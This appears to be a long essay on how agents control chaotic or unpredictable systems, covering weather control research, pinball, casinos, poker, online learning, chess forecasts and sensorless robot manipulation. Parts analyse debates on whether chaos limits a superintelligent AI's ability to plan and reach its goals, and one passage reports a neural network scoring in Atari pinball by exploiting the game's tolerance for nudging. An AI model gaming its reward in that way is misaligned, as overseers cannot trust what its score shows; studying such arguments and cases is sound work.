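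The ribbon's controllers waited for a favorable state and predicted one cycle ahead. The spacecraft's navigators planned months ahead because they could track its position and calculate the gravitational forces very precisely. A little fuel could change the spacecraft's course substantially because its motion was sensitive to small changes, but the navigators could use that sensitivity only because they could predict its effects.

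### Influence that cannot be aimed

A butterfly's small movements can also have large effects on the weather, but the butterfly has none of the navigators' knowledge. In the 1972 lecture that introduced the butterfly effect, Lorenz said that a tornado would be just as sensitive to the wings of millions of other butterflies, and to the activities of more powerful creatures, including people (Park, 2023, *Causation Beyond Manipulation*).

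Park illustrates the problem with the baker's map, which imitates kneading. Each step stretches a square of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the right half on the left. Suppose an agent can choose where a speck starts and wants it to end in the top half of the square. For the speck to be there after two steps, it must start in one of several vertical strips, each a quarter of the square's width. An agent who can place the speck to within 1% of the width can easily do this. For 11 steps, each strip is only 1/2,048 of the width, and the same agent would succeed only about half the time.

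In this map, an agent that acts earlier can steer the speck with a smaller push, but it must know the speck's position more precisely. Six steps before the end, each strip is 1/64 of the width. A sideways push of 1% is always enough to move the speck from a losing strip into a winning one, if the agent knows its position to within about 0.2%. Eleven steps before the end, a push 32 times smaller would be enough, but the agent would need to know the position 32 times more precisely.

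The flap of a butterfly's wing can determine whether a particular tornado happens, but it doesn't make tornadoes more or less likely overall. Park compares a change in the distant past to rolling the dice again. Removing the flap would probably have prevented a given tornado, but only because tornadoes are rare and almost any change would have done the same. Park therefore questions whether the flap counts as a cause of the tornado at all. Even if it does, the butterfly can't control tornadoes, because it has no way to aim its influence.

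### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people could use computers to find where the atmosphere was unstable, then steer the weather with small disturbances in the right places. He is usually credited with saying that we shall predict all the stable processes and control all the unstable ones. The saying comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's recollection of a talk that von Neumann gave in Princeton around 1950. Dyson published the recollection in 1988, in *Infinite in All Directions*, so the wording may be partly his own.

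Dyson thought von Neumann had overlooked chaos, and wrote that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. Two years later, Ott and colleagues' method showed that his claim about control was too strong, at least for small systems. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* describes their work as "very much in the spirit of von Neumann".

People have also tried to weaken real storms. In 1961, an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds near the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud around the storm's centre. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States pursued the idea for two decades in Project Stormfury but could not confirm a robust effect. Japan's Moonshot programme now funds research that aims to find ways of reducing heavy rainfall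 by 2050.

The programme's researchers face a difficulty that doesn't arise with a ribbon. Takemasa Miyoshi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN writes in *A duality principle for chaotic systems* that a small push makes a large difference only after the predictable range has passed. Forecasters therefore can't predict what a push will do once it has grown enough to matter.

### From a toy atmosphere to a simulated storm

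*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) tested a way to control a chaotic system, using Lorenz's three-variable model from 1963. The model's state circles in one of two regions, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and crosses between them at irregular times. The controller's task was to keep the state on one wing. One computer run stood in for nature, and the controller received only noisy measurements of it, taken every eight time steps.

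After each measurement, the controller made three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the state. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller pushed the "real" system at each of the next seven steps. The difference between a forecast that crossed and one that did not determined the direction of the push. Miyoshi and Sun did 40 runs of 8,000 steps at each setting, and counted a run as a success only if the state never left its wing.

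With forecasts about four circuits long and pushes of size 0.05, the controller succeeded in 39 of the 40 runs. It succeeded in only two with pushes of 0.02 and in 21 with pushes of 0.5, so larger pushes were not always better. Random pushes were ineffective.

The successful pushes were much smaller than the typical error of 0.32 in the controller's estimate of the state. A single push that small would be hard to aim, but a controller warned four circuits ahead has time for more than 200 pushes, each based on a recent forecast. Miyoshi and Sun found that pushes which did not avert a crossing by themselves were essential, because their effects accumulated.

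One result suggests that better knowledge may not always mean better control. When the controller could measure only one of the three variables, its estimates were nearly three times worse, yet it succeeded in every run with pushes between 0.03 and 0.1. Perhaps its more varied forecasts gave earlier warning.

Miyoshi and Sun's controller rarely succeeded when its forecasts covered less than about two and a half circuits, roughly the time a crossing takes to develop. This minimum was partly due to their method. Yohei Sawada's *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) compared their controller with his own, which uses all the forecasts together instead of the difference between two of them. Sawada's controller worked with shorter forecasts, and it needed smaller pushes for the same forecast length.

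*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) extended the approach to a larger toy atmosphere, where small pushes prevented extreme events. Sawada and colleagues then simulated an idealised tropical cyclone in a realistic weather model and let a controller remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the storm's centre. Every hour for three days, the controller used 100 one-hour forecasts to decide where to act. The goal was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

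The interventions weakened the storm and substantially reduced its strongest winds in five of six settings. The controller failed in the sixth, which restricted it to the fewest places. It mostly dried the air about 250 km from the centre, which weakened the thunderstorms in the eyewall. The area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 km², while an earlier study of cooling the ocean surface estimated that around 100,000 km² would be needed.

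The controller looked only one hour ahead during the 72-hour campaign, but it had hourly readings of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km across the storm, with very small errors, and its forecasts came from the same model that generated the storm. The drying was also fairly drastic, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50%. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that the method is feasible. They tested it on only one storm, so nobody knows how often it would work.

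Other researchers are looking for ways to find interventions with less computation. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", the use of small, well-timed pushes to divert extreme weather, but describes optimising them in a full model of the atmosphere as computationally impractical. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) instead searches for interventions using forecast models trained on data, which run much faster.

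### Errors that flow in from outside

Miyoshi's duality principle treats weather control as the reverse of forecasting. Forecasters repeatedly adjust a computer model so that it follows the real atmosphere. A controller would repeatedly adjust the real atmosphere so that it follows a simulated one in which, for example, a typhoon does no damage. RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) suggests that control becomes much easier to maintain once the real atmosphere matches the simulated one.

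Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, draws a less hopeful conclusion from the same comparison. Forecasters have to alter a global model substantially over large areas to keep it in line with the real atmosphere, and nobody can make such changes to the atmosphere itself. Sawada therefore asks what a controller can achieve by acting only within a small region.

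Inside the region, the controls shrink the gap between the actual weather and the target at a rate γ. Outside it, where nobody acts, the gap grows at the natural rate λ and leaks back in with a strength b. If the gaps start at E_in inside the region and E_out outside it, and the controls are strong, the gap inside stays below its starting size for a time of about

(1/λ) ln[(γ + λ) E_in / (b E_out)].

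Because of the logarithm, this control window behaves much like the prediction horizon. Doubling the strength of the controls extends the window by less than the time the outside gap takes to double.

Sawada tested this on a simplified chaotic flow, using 100 pairs of actual and target histories. Controls placed densely enough over the whole area made the flow follow its target. The same controls placed only in the target region worked only briefly before errors from outside the region overwhelmed them. The duration varied a lot between pairs, and the controls did better when the target differed from the natural course mainly inside the region. Sawada concludes that a weather controller should aim for temporary success and keep switching to new targets.

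Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, typically needs to observe the full physical state of a chaotic flow, but real sensors give partial and noisy readings. One recent approach uses a simplified model to predict the flow, corrects the predictions with sensor readings as they arrive, and trains the controller on the corrected estimates.

### How far sensitivity helps

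In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, the forum participant who had called chaotic systems "steerable" later argued more precisely that, for an agent with any influence at all, some finite precision of measurement and modelling would be enough to largely control the system as far into the future as the agent likes. This is right for a system like the logistic map, provided that the agent keeps acting and outside disturbances are small enough. But each push must at least cancel the latest disturbance and measurement error, so arbitrarily weak pushes require both to be arbitrarily small. Chaos reduces the force that control requires but increases the information it requires. Whether this helps an agent depends on whether it has more force or more information. A laboratory with a ribbon and a position sensor has plenty of information, while a government facing a typhoon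 is short of both information and force.

Sensitivity also helps only with motions the system can already produce. Ott and colleagues select among existing orbits and do not try to create very different ones, and Miyoshi and Sun hope to control the weather only within its natural variability.

The agent must also keep making corrections to stay in control. If the logistic map's controller switches off when x is 0.0001 from the fixed point, the deviation will reach about 0.1 within a dozen steps. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), part of the same investigation as the pinball essay, accepts that weather is partly controllable but says the controller would have to adjust its inputs daily as uncertainty grows. On the forum, another participant pointed out that other agents with faster feedback loops could cancel the effects of a small push as they appeared, using much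 less intelligence than it took to plan the push.

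## Playing well without knowing the next move or throw

Good pinball players spend much of their time stopping the ball. They trap it on a raised flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger describes this style and adds in a note that it makes for a boring game. He and Gwern agree that experts play this way, but they draw different conclusions from it about the limits of skill.

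### Expert pinball

Heninger takes the experts' avoidance of the chaotic parts of the table as a sign of a ceiling on scores. Gwern replied that control usually means avoiding such situations, and that Heninger had not shown that the ceiling exists or where it is.

Suppose a player misses the ramp once in 50 shots. A miss sends the ball among the bumpers, and one time in four it then drops between the flippers. This player loses the ball once every 200 shots on average. If practice cuts the misses to one in 500, the player will average 2,000 shots per ball. The ball's path among the bumpers is still just as unpredictable, and the ball is just as likely to drop between the flippers from there, but the score is about ten times higher.

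So chaos in one part of the table does not cap the score of a player who can keep reducing how often the ball goes there. To establish a cap, Heninger would need to show that the rate of misses cannot fall below some level. His 12-bounce calculation doesn't show this, because a clean shot from a trapped ball to a ramp involves no bounces off disks.

Chaos still puts the player at a disadvantage. If the targets among the bumpers yield more points per minute than the ramp, an expert who could predict the ball's path there would shoot for them. Heninger's reading is right to the extent that chaos takes options away and may limit how fast anyone can score, but Gwern is right that it doesn't limit the total score.

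Gwern has claimed that professionals can play pinball for literally days without losing a ball. The official record for continuous play is 62 hours and 21 minutes, set by Andrew Robishaw in Florida in September 2023, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest marathon playing pinball*. But he played many games in that time and took breaks. He told Kineticist, in *Drew Robishaw Broke the Pinball Playing Record at 48 Hours*, that the machine gave him ten balls per game instead of the usual three, and that he reached its final stage only once. He stopped because lack of sleep was making him black out for seconds at a time.

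Robishaw also mentions watching Eric Stone, a multiple world champion, play "countless hours" on a single game. That is better evidence for Gwern's view, though Robishaw doesn't say how many balls Stone lost. The record supports the claims that games can last very long and that fatigue limits players, but not that a player can keep one ball in play for days.

Tournament organisers have the opposite problem, because long games hold up the queue. The *Director Guide* of the Professional & Amateur Pinball Association (PAPA) advises them on how to make machines harder. In its example, games on Stern's Spider-Man typically run long because most shots feed the ball safely back to the flippers. Removing the post between the flippers shortens these games without changing how people play. On Terminator 2, the same change makes the game far more random, because the main strategy is to shoot at a target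 that the ball ricochets off towards the middle.

Unpredictability therefore does more damage when the player cannot avoid it. The guide's clearest example is flipper hop, a tiny bounce the ball sometimes makes as it rolls onto a flipper. The hop can turn a good ramp shot into a lost ball. It is too inconsistent for players to learn to adjust for it, and it comes so soon before the shot that they have almost no time to react. This fits the weaker planning premise, which says that an agent needs foresight only over its response time.

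In 1976, the writer and player Roger Sharpe demonstrated pinball to New York City's council, which had banned the game as gambling, to prove that it involved skill. He named the lane he hoped the ball would go down, pulled back the plunger and sent it there. The council voted unanimously to lift the ban. Sharpe needed to predict only the first moments of the ball's path to show that he had some control over it.

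### Pinball on a screen

For Video Pinball, an Atari 2600 game that researchers use to test learning programs, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists 16,257 points for random play, 17,668 for an ordinary player and 89,218,328 for the human record. The ordinary player barely beats random play, while the record is about 5,000 times the ordinary player's score. A researcher who tested only ordinary players might conclude that the game was almost pure luck.

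The programs in these tables score far above the ordinary player and far below the record. MuZero, which plans with a learned model, scored 775,304. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports 999,999 for its own program, which looks more like the limit of a six-digit counter than a measure of skill. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that researchers often stop each game after 30 minutes, and that several programs were still playing Video Pinball when time ran out. The human records took hours, so the gap between programs and record-holders is partly a difference in playing time.

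The Atari emulator can also be used to test open-loop play, in which a program acts without using the screen. The emulator is deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game, and a program can score well by memorising a good sequence. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues made the emulator sometimes repeat the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Toromanoff and colleagues use the same method, with a 25% chance of a repeat. The repeats greatly lowered the score of a program that relied on memorised sequences, but not of one that had learned a more robust policy.

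A neural network learned to play Atari pinball in a way that Heninger's experts would recognise. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, calculated which parts of the screen affected the network's choices. Without using the flippers, the network moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the table so that the ball passed back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This works only because the software tolerates so much nudging. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that a real machine would probably tilt after a few strong movements, ending play on that ball.

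### Averages

Once a roulette wheel and ball are spinning, the casino can no longer influence them and does not know where the ball will land. But the casino's income depends on the total of many bets, which is much easier to predict than a single spin.

A roulette wheel with a single zero has 37 pockets. An even-money bet, such as one on red, wins on 18 of them and loses on 19, so the casino gains an average of 1/37 of a unit per one-unit bet. Over 10,000 such bets, it expects to win about 270 units. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its expected value, is about 100 units. The casino ends up behind only if it does about 2.7 standard deviations worse than expected, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

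After 100 bets, the casino expects to be 2.7 units ahead, with a standard deviation of 10. It will be behind about 36% of the time and exactly even another 8%. The expected profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. After a million bets, the casino can expect about 27,000 units, give or take 1,000.

This works only if the bets are many, small and largely independent. If a gambler stakes 10,000 units on a single spin, the casino's expected profit is still 270 units, but it has a 49% chance of losing 10,000. Casinos limit the size of bets to avoid this. Neither the casino nor the gamblers can predict the ball, but the extra pocket gives the casino the advantage, and averaging makes its profits and the gamblers' losses equally dependable.

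The casino doesn't need to predict single spins, but it also depends on its customers being bad at predicting them. A bet on a single number pays 35 to 1 and normally has a 1 in 37 chance of winning, so it becomes profitable for anyone who can find a pocket with more than a 1 in 36 chance. People have managed this by timing the ball and wheel. In 1961, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon tried out a wearable computer for the purpose.

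In backgammon, players move according to dice they can't predict, and skilled players try to reach positions that most throws will suit. Suppose a player has to leave a lone piece where the opponent might hit it. If the piece is six points in front of an opposing piece and nothing is in the way, 17 of the 36 possible throws will hit it. If it is seven points in front, only six throws will, because no single die can cover the distance. A player who knows this can cut the risk from 47% to 17% without knowing the next throw.

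A small advantage like this adds up over many games, as it does for the casino. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game will win more than half of 101 games about 84% of the time.

TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. It looked only two or three moves ahead, then used a neural network to estimate each side's chances of winning from the resulting positions. It could estimate those chances without knowing what the later throws would be.

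### Randomising against an opponent

Unlike dice, an opponent may work out what a player is going to do and exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can prevent this by choosing at random, giving each throw a probability of one third. The player then has an equal chance of winning, drawing or losing, whatever the opponent does and even if the opponent knows the method. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the expected result is zero. The player doesn't have to predict the opponent's throws to achieve this.

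The guarantee applies to the average. After 100 rounds, the random player will typically be about eight points ahead or behind.

The method also gives up every chance to profit from the opponent's habits. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins one unit if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, a matcher who always shows heads gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units per round, or 200 units over 1,000 rounds, while a matcher who tosses a fair coin gains nothing on average.

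If the matcher shows heads with probability q and the opponent does so with probability h, the matcher's expected gain per round is

(2q − 1)(2h − 1).

This is zero at q = ½, whatever h is. Moving q away from ½ lets the matcher gain from a correct guess about h, but increases the loss from a wrong one. The matcher with q = ¾ gains 0.1 per round from the 60% opponent, but loses 0.5 per round if the opponent switches to tails every time. Always showing heads doubles both figures.

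In 1928, von Neumann proved that each player has a mix like this in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The mix guarantees the player at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. When both players use such mixes, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, a situation called an equilibrium.

### Bluffing by formula

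Equilibrium play in poker includes bluffing at a fixed rate. For example, in the last round of betting, with one unit in the pot, a player who holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another unit. To call, the opponent must risk one unit to win two. If a third of these bets are bluffs, calling wins two units a third of the time and loses one unit the rest of the time, so it averages zero, the same as folding. The bettor doesn't need to predict whether the opponent will call or fold.

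The opponent can protect against bluffs in the same way, by calling half the time. The bluffer then wins the pot as often as they lose a bet the size of the pot.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who randomises evenly can never expect to profit, because every reply does equally well against that strategy. Poker players, however, can make real mistakes in many ways, such as folding a hand too good to fold. An equilibrium player profits from such mistakes without having to predict who will make them or when.

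In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per hand against it. Two years later, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker without fixed bet sizes. It aimed to approximate equilibrium play instead of looking for its opponents' habits. With three or more players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, though programs have beaten professionals in those games too.

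### Learning from a sequence that may follow no pattern

A matcher who doesn't know whether the opponent favours heads wants to profit from any habit the opponent has and lose little if there is none. Hedge, an algorithm Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, comes close to doing both.

The agent chooses among N options in each of T rounds. After each round, it learns how much it would have lost with each option, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each option starts with a weight of 1. After every round, the agent multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, so options with higher losses lose more of their weight. The agent then picks its next option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

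Let L be the agent's total expected loss and L* the total loss of the single option that turns out best. The difference L − L* is the agent's regret, which measures how much worse it did than someone who knew the best option from the start but had to stick to it. With a suitable η, Hedge guarantees that

L − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

The proof follows the total of all the weights. When the agent expects to lose heavily in a round, much of the weight must be on options that lost heavily, so the total shrinks a lot. A standard inequality gives a final total of at most N e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But the total can't be less than the weight of the best option alone, which is e^(−ηL*). Comparing the two gives

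L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

The proof doesn't assume that the losses follow a pattern. They may come from a chaotic system or from an opponent who knows the algorithm, as long as the opponent must act before seeing the agent's random choice. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round.

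In matching pennies, let each mismatch count as a loss of 1. If the opponent shows heads in 600 of 1,000 rounds, always showing heads would lose 400 rounds. With two options, Hedge has a regret of at most 18.6, so its expected loss is at most 419 rounds. Its expected net gain is then at least 162 units, compared with 200 for a matcher who knew about the habit from the start. Against the cleverest possible opponent, its expected net loss over 1,000 rounds is at most 37 units.

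Hedge predicts in a loose sense, because it favours whatever has worked so far, but its guarantee holds even when past results don't help predict future ones. The guarantee's weakness is that it only compares Hedge with the best option, so if every option does badly, Hedge will do about as badly as that one.

### Predicting the winner of a chess game

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, but a weak player still cannot predict a strong one's moves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program much stronger than any human. A person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict all its moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human.

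The usual rating system for chess makes such forecasts routinely. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the formula gives the stronger player an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 1,000 gives about 0.997. The formula does not use the moves at all.

Someone can know the result of a game against Stockfish without knowing the moves that produce it. A person who tried to forecast the game by guessing each of Stockfish's moves would in effect be simulating a player of their own strength, and would expect an even match. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that a surprising move from a stronger player is evidence of consequences the weaker player has not seen. The weaker player should trust Stockfish's rating over their own analysis.

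The example clearly separates predicting an outcome from predicting the trajectory that leads to it, but it is weaker as evidence against the planning premise. The forecaster isn't the one controlling the game, and Stockfish itself looks ahead through enormous numbers of possible continuations, even though it can't predict which one its opponent will choose.

The page also claims that the smarter an AI is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. This seems right for chess, where the goal is known and skill nearly always decides the result, but it would be wrong for rock-paper-scissors against a player who randomises evenly.

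### Where chance does set a ceiling

Against such a player, every strategy has an expected result of zero. A beginner and a superintelligence would do equally well, and neither would improve with practice. This is the kind of ceiling Heninger had in mind. If the opponent instead shows heads 60% of the time, independently in each round, the ceiling rises to an average of 0.2 units per round, which anyone who notices the habit can reach.

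This ceiling applies only if the players follow the rules. Gwern mentioned a robot from Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory in Tokyo that wins at rock-paper-scissors by using a high-speed camera. It recognises the shape a person's hand is starting to form and makes the winning shape before the person can notice the delay. Choosing randomly doesn't help the person, because the robot waits until they have chosen. People are also poor at choosing randomly, so a real opponent is often easier to beat than a truly random one.

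Tetris limits players in a different way. Pieces of seven shapes fall into a well ten squares wide, and the player must fit them together because only complete rows disappear. In 1997, the mathematician Heidi Burgiel proved that every player loses within 70,000 pieces if the game deals only alternating S and Z pieces. If the game picks each piece at random, a run like this will almost certainly come up eventually, so no player can survive forever.

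But the chance that any particular 70,000 pieces match the sequence is about 1 in 10^59,000, so the sequence has no effect on how well anyone plays. Many modern versions deal the seven shapes in shuffled sets, so the sequence can't occur in them.

A Tetris player who saw all 70,000 pieces of the losing sequence in advance would still lose, because the pieces fill the well however they are placed. But a rock-paper-scissors player who could foresee an opponent's throws would win every round.

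## Plans that work whichever outcome occurs

A rock-paper-scissors player who throws at random has the same expected result against every opponent. Some plans go further and bring a system to one chosen state wherever it starts, so the agent doesn't need to predict or measure the starting state. *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* (Goldberg, 1993) gives the example of a robot at an unknown position in an empty square room. If it drives north until a wall must have stopped it, and then west for long enough, it will end up in the northwest corner. The robot's uncertainty about its position shrinks as it moves, even though the control is open-loop.

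### Nine button presses

Consider a machine with four states, numbered 0 to 3, and two buttons. Button a moves the machine to the next state, and from 3 back to 0. Button b moves it from 3 to 0 and does nothing in the other states. Someone who cannot see the machine can still bring it to state 0 by pressing b, a, a, a, b, a, a, a, b:

| Press | States the machine may now be in |
|---|---|
| none yet | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
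| b | 0, 1, 2 |
| a | 1, 2, 3 |
| a | 0, 2, 3 |
| a | 0, 1, 3 |
| b | 0, 1 |
| a | 1, 2 |
| a | 2, 3 |
| a | 0, 3 |
| b | 0 |

Button a never reduces the number of possible states. Button b reduces it whenever 3 and 0 are both possible, because it sends the machine to 0 from either one. Pressing a moves the possible states around until b can merge two of them.

The Slovak computer scientist Ján Černý described this machine in 1964. No shorter sequence resets it, according to *Synchronizing Automata and the Černý Conjecture* (Volkov, 2008). A person who always eliminates the next possible state as quickly as they can gets down to two states after four presses instead of five, but needs ten presses in total.

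Not every machine has a reset sequence. If the machine had only button a, pressing it would never narrow down the four possible states. Černý proved that a reset sequence exists exactly when, for every pair of states, some sequence of actions takes both to the same state. The baker's map fails this test because chaos magnifies the differences between specks, and two specks that start in different places never reach the same place. The motion of Heninger's frictionless ball also fails, because it could in principle run backwards.

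Černý's machines with n states need (n − 1)² presses to reset, which is 9,801 for 100 states. Szykuła (2026) reports in *Synchronizing Automata* that the conjecture that no resettable machine with n states needs more is still open. Černý's machines are extreme cases. A two-button machine wired at random almost always has a reset sequence, and the length of the shortest one grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the number of states.

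Volkov mentions satellites as a use for such sequences, because controllers on Earth cannot observe a satellite while it is behind the Moon. He also speculates about DNA computers. Researchers have produced solutions with three trillion identical molecular machines in each microlitre, which may end up in different states. Nobody could track them one by one, but a DNA molecule that encodes a reset sequence might return them all to the same state.

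### Orienting parts without looking at them

Factories face a similar problem when parts arrive in different orientations but must all point the same way for assembly. Volkov describes a square part with a bump on one side, travelling along a conveyor belt in one of four orientations. A high obstacle beside the belt turns every part by 90 degrees, while a low obstacle turns a part only if its bump points down. The high obstacle therefore works as button a and the low one as button b. Nine fixed obstacles, placed in the order of the button presses, will leave every part pointing the same way, with no sensors and no moving machinery except the belt.

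In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, Erdmann and Mason (1988) used a tray that a robot arm could tilt. An object dropped into the tray slides along the walls and into corners, and some tilts leave it with fewer possible orientations. Their program uses a simple model of sliding to search for a sequence of tilts that leaves only one possible orientation. They tried the plans on a real robot and reported that "sometimes the programs work".

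Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorless Pose Determination Using Randomized Action Sequences*, tested whether the tilts need to be planned. Erdmann and Mason's plan orients an L-shaped Allen key in five tilts. Mannam and colleagues simulated 43 random sequences of 50 tilts, each from 10,000 random starting positions. In 29 of the sequences, the key finished in the same grid cell from every starting position, and the quickest of these took eight tilts. The cells were rather coarse, as each covered a quarter of the tray's width, a quarter of its length and a quarter turn of the key.

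Mannam and colleagues repeated the eight-tilt sequence on simulated trays whose friction varied from place to place. The sequence still worked on 10 of the 13 trays with little variation, but on none of the seven with more variation. A fixed plan cannot correct for a key that sticks halfway, so its success depends on the tray behaving roughly as expected.

Goldberg's method uses a gripper with two parallel jaws. In each step, the gripper turns to a chosen angle, closes as far as it can and opens again. As the jaws close, the part rotates until one of its edges lies flat against a jaw.

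After a robot squeezes a rectangle 3 cm long and 2 cm wide, either the rectangle's long sides or its short sides lie along the gripper's jaws, and the robot doesn't know which. A squeeze brings the long sides flat against the jaws if they start within about 56 degrees of that position. So the robot turns the gripper by 45 degrees and squeezes again. In both cases the long sides are now 45 degrees from the jaws, so they end up flat. The plan still works if the angle before the second squeeze is off by up to about 11 degrees. The rectangle may be turned by 180 degrees, but it looks the same either way.

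For other shapes, Goldberg's program works backwards. It finds the widest range of angles that one squeeze turns into a single orientation. Then it finds a wider range that one squeeze shrinks enough to fit inside the previous one, and repeats this until the range covers every angle the part could start at. Goldberg proved that such a plan exists for every flat part with a polygonal outline, although symmetry can leave the final orientation ambiguous. The proof assumes slow motion and no friction between the part and the jaws.

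A variant of the method pushes the part with one jaw before squeezing it. The part's exact path depends on microscopic variations in the surface under it, but Goldberg's co-worker Matthew Mason had shown that the direction in which it turns depends only on where its centre of mass is. The plan needs only this direction, so its outcome can be proved without predicting the part's path. In laboratory trials on two robots, the plans for two test shapes worked nearly every time. Goldberg suspected that the few failures came from pushing too short a distance or from errors in the estimated centre of mass.

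### Systems that correct their own errors

Goldberg's plan needs a new squeeze for each reduction in uncertainty. Other systems repeat a single motion forever, and their errors shrink because of how the machine is built.

In 1908, Andrew Stephenson found that a pendulum can stand upside down if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. Pyotr Kapitza explained the effect in 1951. Near the top of each stroke, the pivot accelerates downwards, which pulls the rod towards the vertical. Near the bottom, it accelerates upwards, which tips the rod over. The shaking also makes the rod wobble, so it leans slightly further at the top of the stroke than at the bottom. This makes the pull towards the vertical a little stronger than the push away from it, and averaged over a cycle, the difference can overcome gravity.

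For a light rod of length ℓ with a weight on the end, the upright position is stable when

Aω > √(2gℓ),

where A is how far the pivot moves each way, ω is the angular frequency of the shaking and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 10 cm rod whose pivot moves 5 mm each way needs about 45 shakes per second. At twice that rate, it will return from any lean up to about 75 degrees, and friction at the pivot will gradually bring it to rest upright.

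Shaking the pivot works without anyone measuring the rod or predicting which way it will fall. In the one-variable system used earlier to explain feedback, no fixed list of pushes could stop errors from growing, because each push moved every possible path by the same amount. When the pivot shakes, however, the force on the rod depends on how far it leans. The shaking therefore changes how errors grow, so an open-loop plan is enough.

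The Blind Juggler, a robot from ETH Zurich, bounces a ball on a paddle without any sensors. In *Design and Analysis of a Blind Juggling Robot*, Reist and D'Andrea (2012) report bounces up to 2 m high. The paddle is slightly concave, so a ball that lands off centre rebounds towards the middle. If we ignore the ball's spin, the hollow in a paddle 30 cm across should be no more than about 3 mm deep for 2 m bounces, or the ball will overshoot the centre by more with each bounce.

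The timing of the bounces corrects itself too, because the paddle is slowing down as it rises to meet the ball. A ball that arrives early meets a faster paddle, which knocks it higher and makes its next arrival later, while a late ball gets a weaker hit. If the ball keeps 80% of its speed when it bounces off a still surface, the equations of free fall show that this works for any paddle deceleration up to about that of gravity. Over nearly all of this range, timing errors shrink by about a fifth per bounce on average.

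Make's *"Blind Juggler" bounces ball without sensory input* describes the paddle's design as a built-in form of feedback. This is a fair description of the physics, but the robot never measures anything or chooses an action in response. Reist and D'Andrea calculated in advance how small errors in nine quantities, including spin, would change from one bounce to the next. They then chose the paddle's curvature and deceleration to make those errors shrink and to keep the effect of random disturbances small.

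A ball on a vibrating plate is also a textbook example of chaos, because its bounces become irregular if the plate moves too violently. The designers of the Blind Juggler choose settings that avoid this chaotic motion instead of trying to control it.

### Linking one safe region to the next

Self-correction usually works only from a limited range of states. Kapitza's pendulum will not recover if it leans too far, and the Blind Juggler cannot save a ball that misses the paddle. An agent that starts outside the range needs another way to get into it.

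Robert Burridge, Alfred Rizzi and Daniel Koditschek described a solution in 1999, using a robot arm that bats a ball with a paddle. They gave the robot several controllers, each of which reliably brings the ball from a certain region of positions and speeds to a smaller goal region. They arranged the controllers in a sequence, so that each one's goal region lies inside the starting region of the next. At every moment, the robot uses the latest controller in the sequence that can handle the ball's current state. The robot could bounce the ball past an obstacle and then bring it to rest on the paddle. If something knocks the ball back, the robot returns to an earlier controller and continues from there.

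Russ Tedrake of MIT and his colleagues later developed a way to build these chains by computer. Their program plans a path to the goal, designs a feedback controller to follow it, and calculates a region around the path from which the controller provably succeeds. It then adds paths that lead into existing regions until the regions cover the states from which the goal can be reached.

Goldberg's sequence of squeezes is a similar chain, but it works without sensors. In both kinds of chain, the planner must predict which region each step will end in, but not where in that region. This allows plans far longer than any detailed forecast, if each step is dependable. If a chain without sensors has ten steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole plan works only about 90% of the time. A robot with sensors can do better because it can notice a failure and try again.

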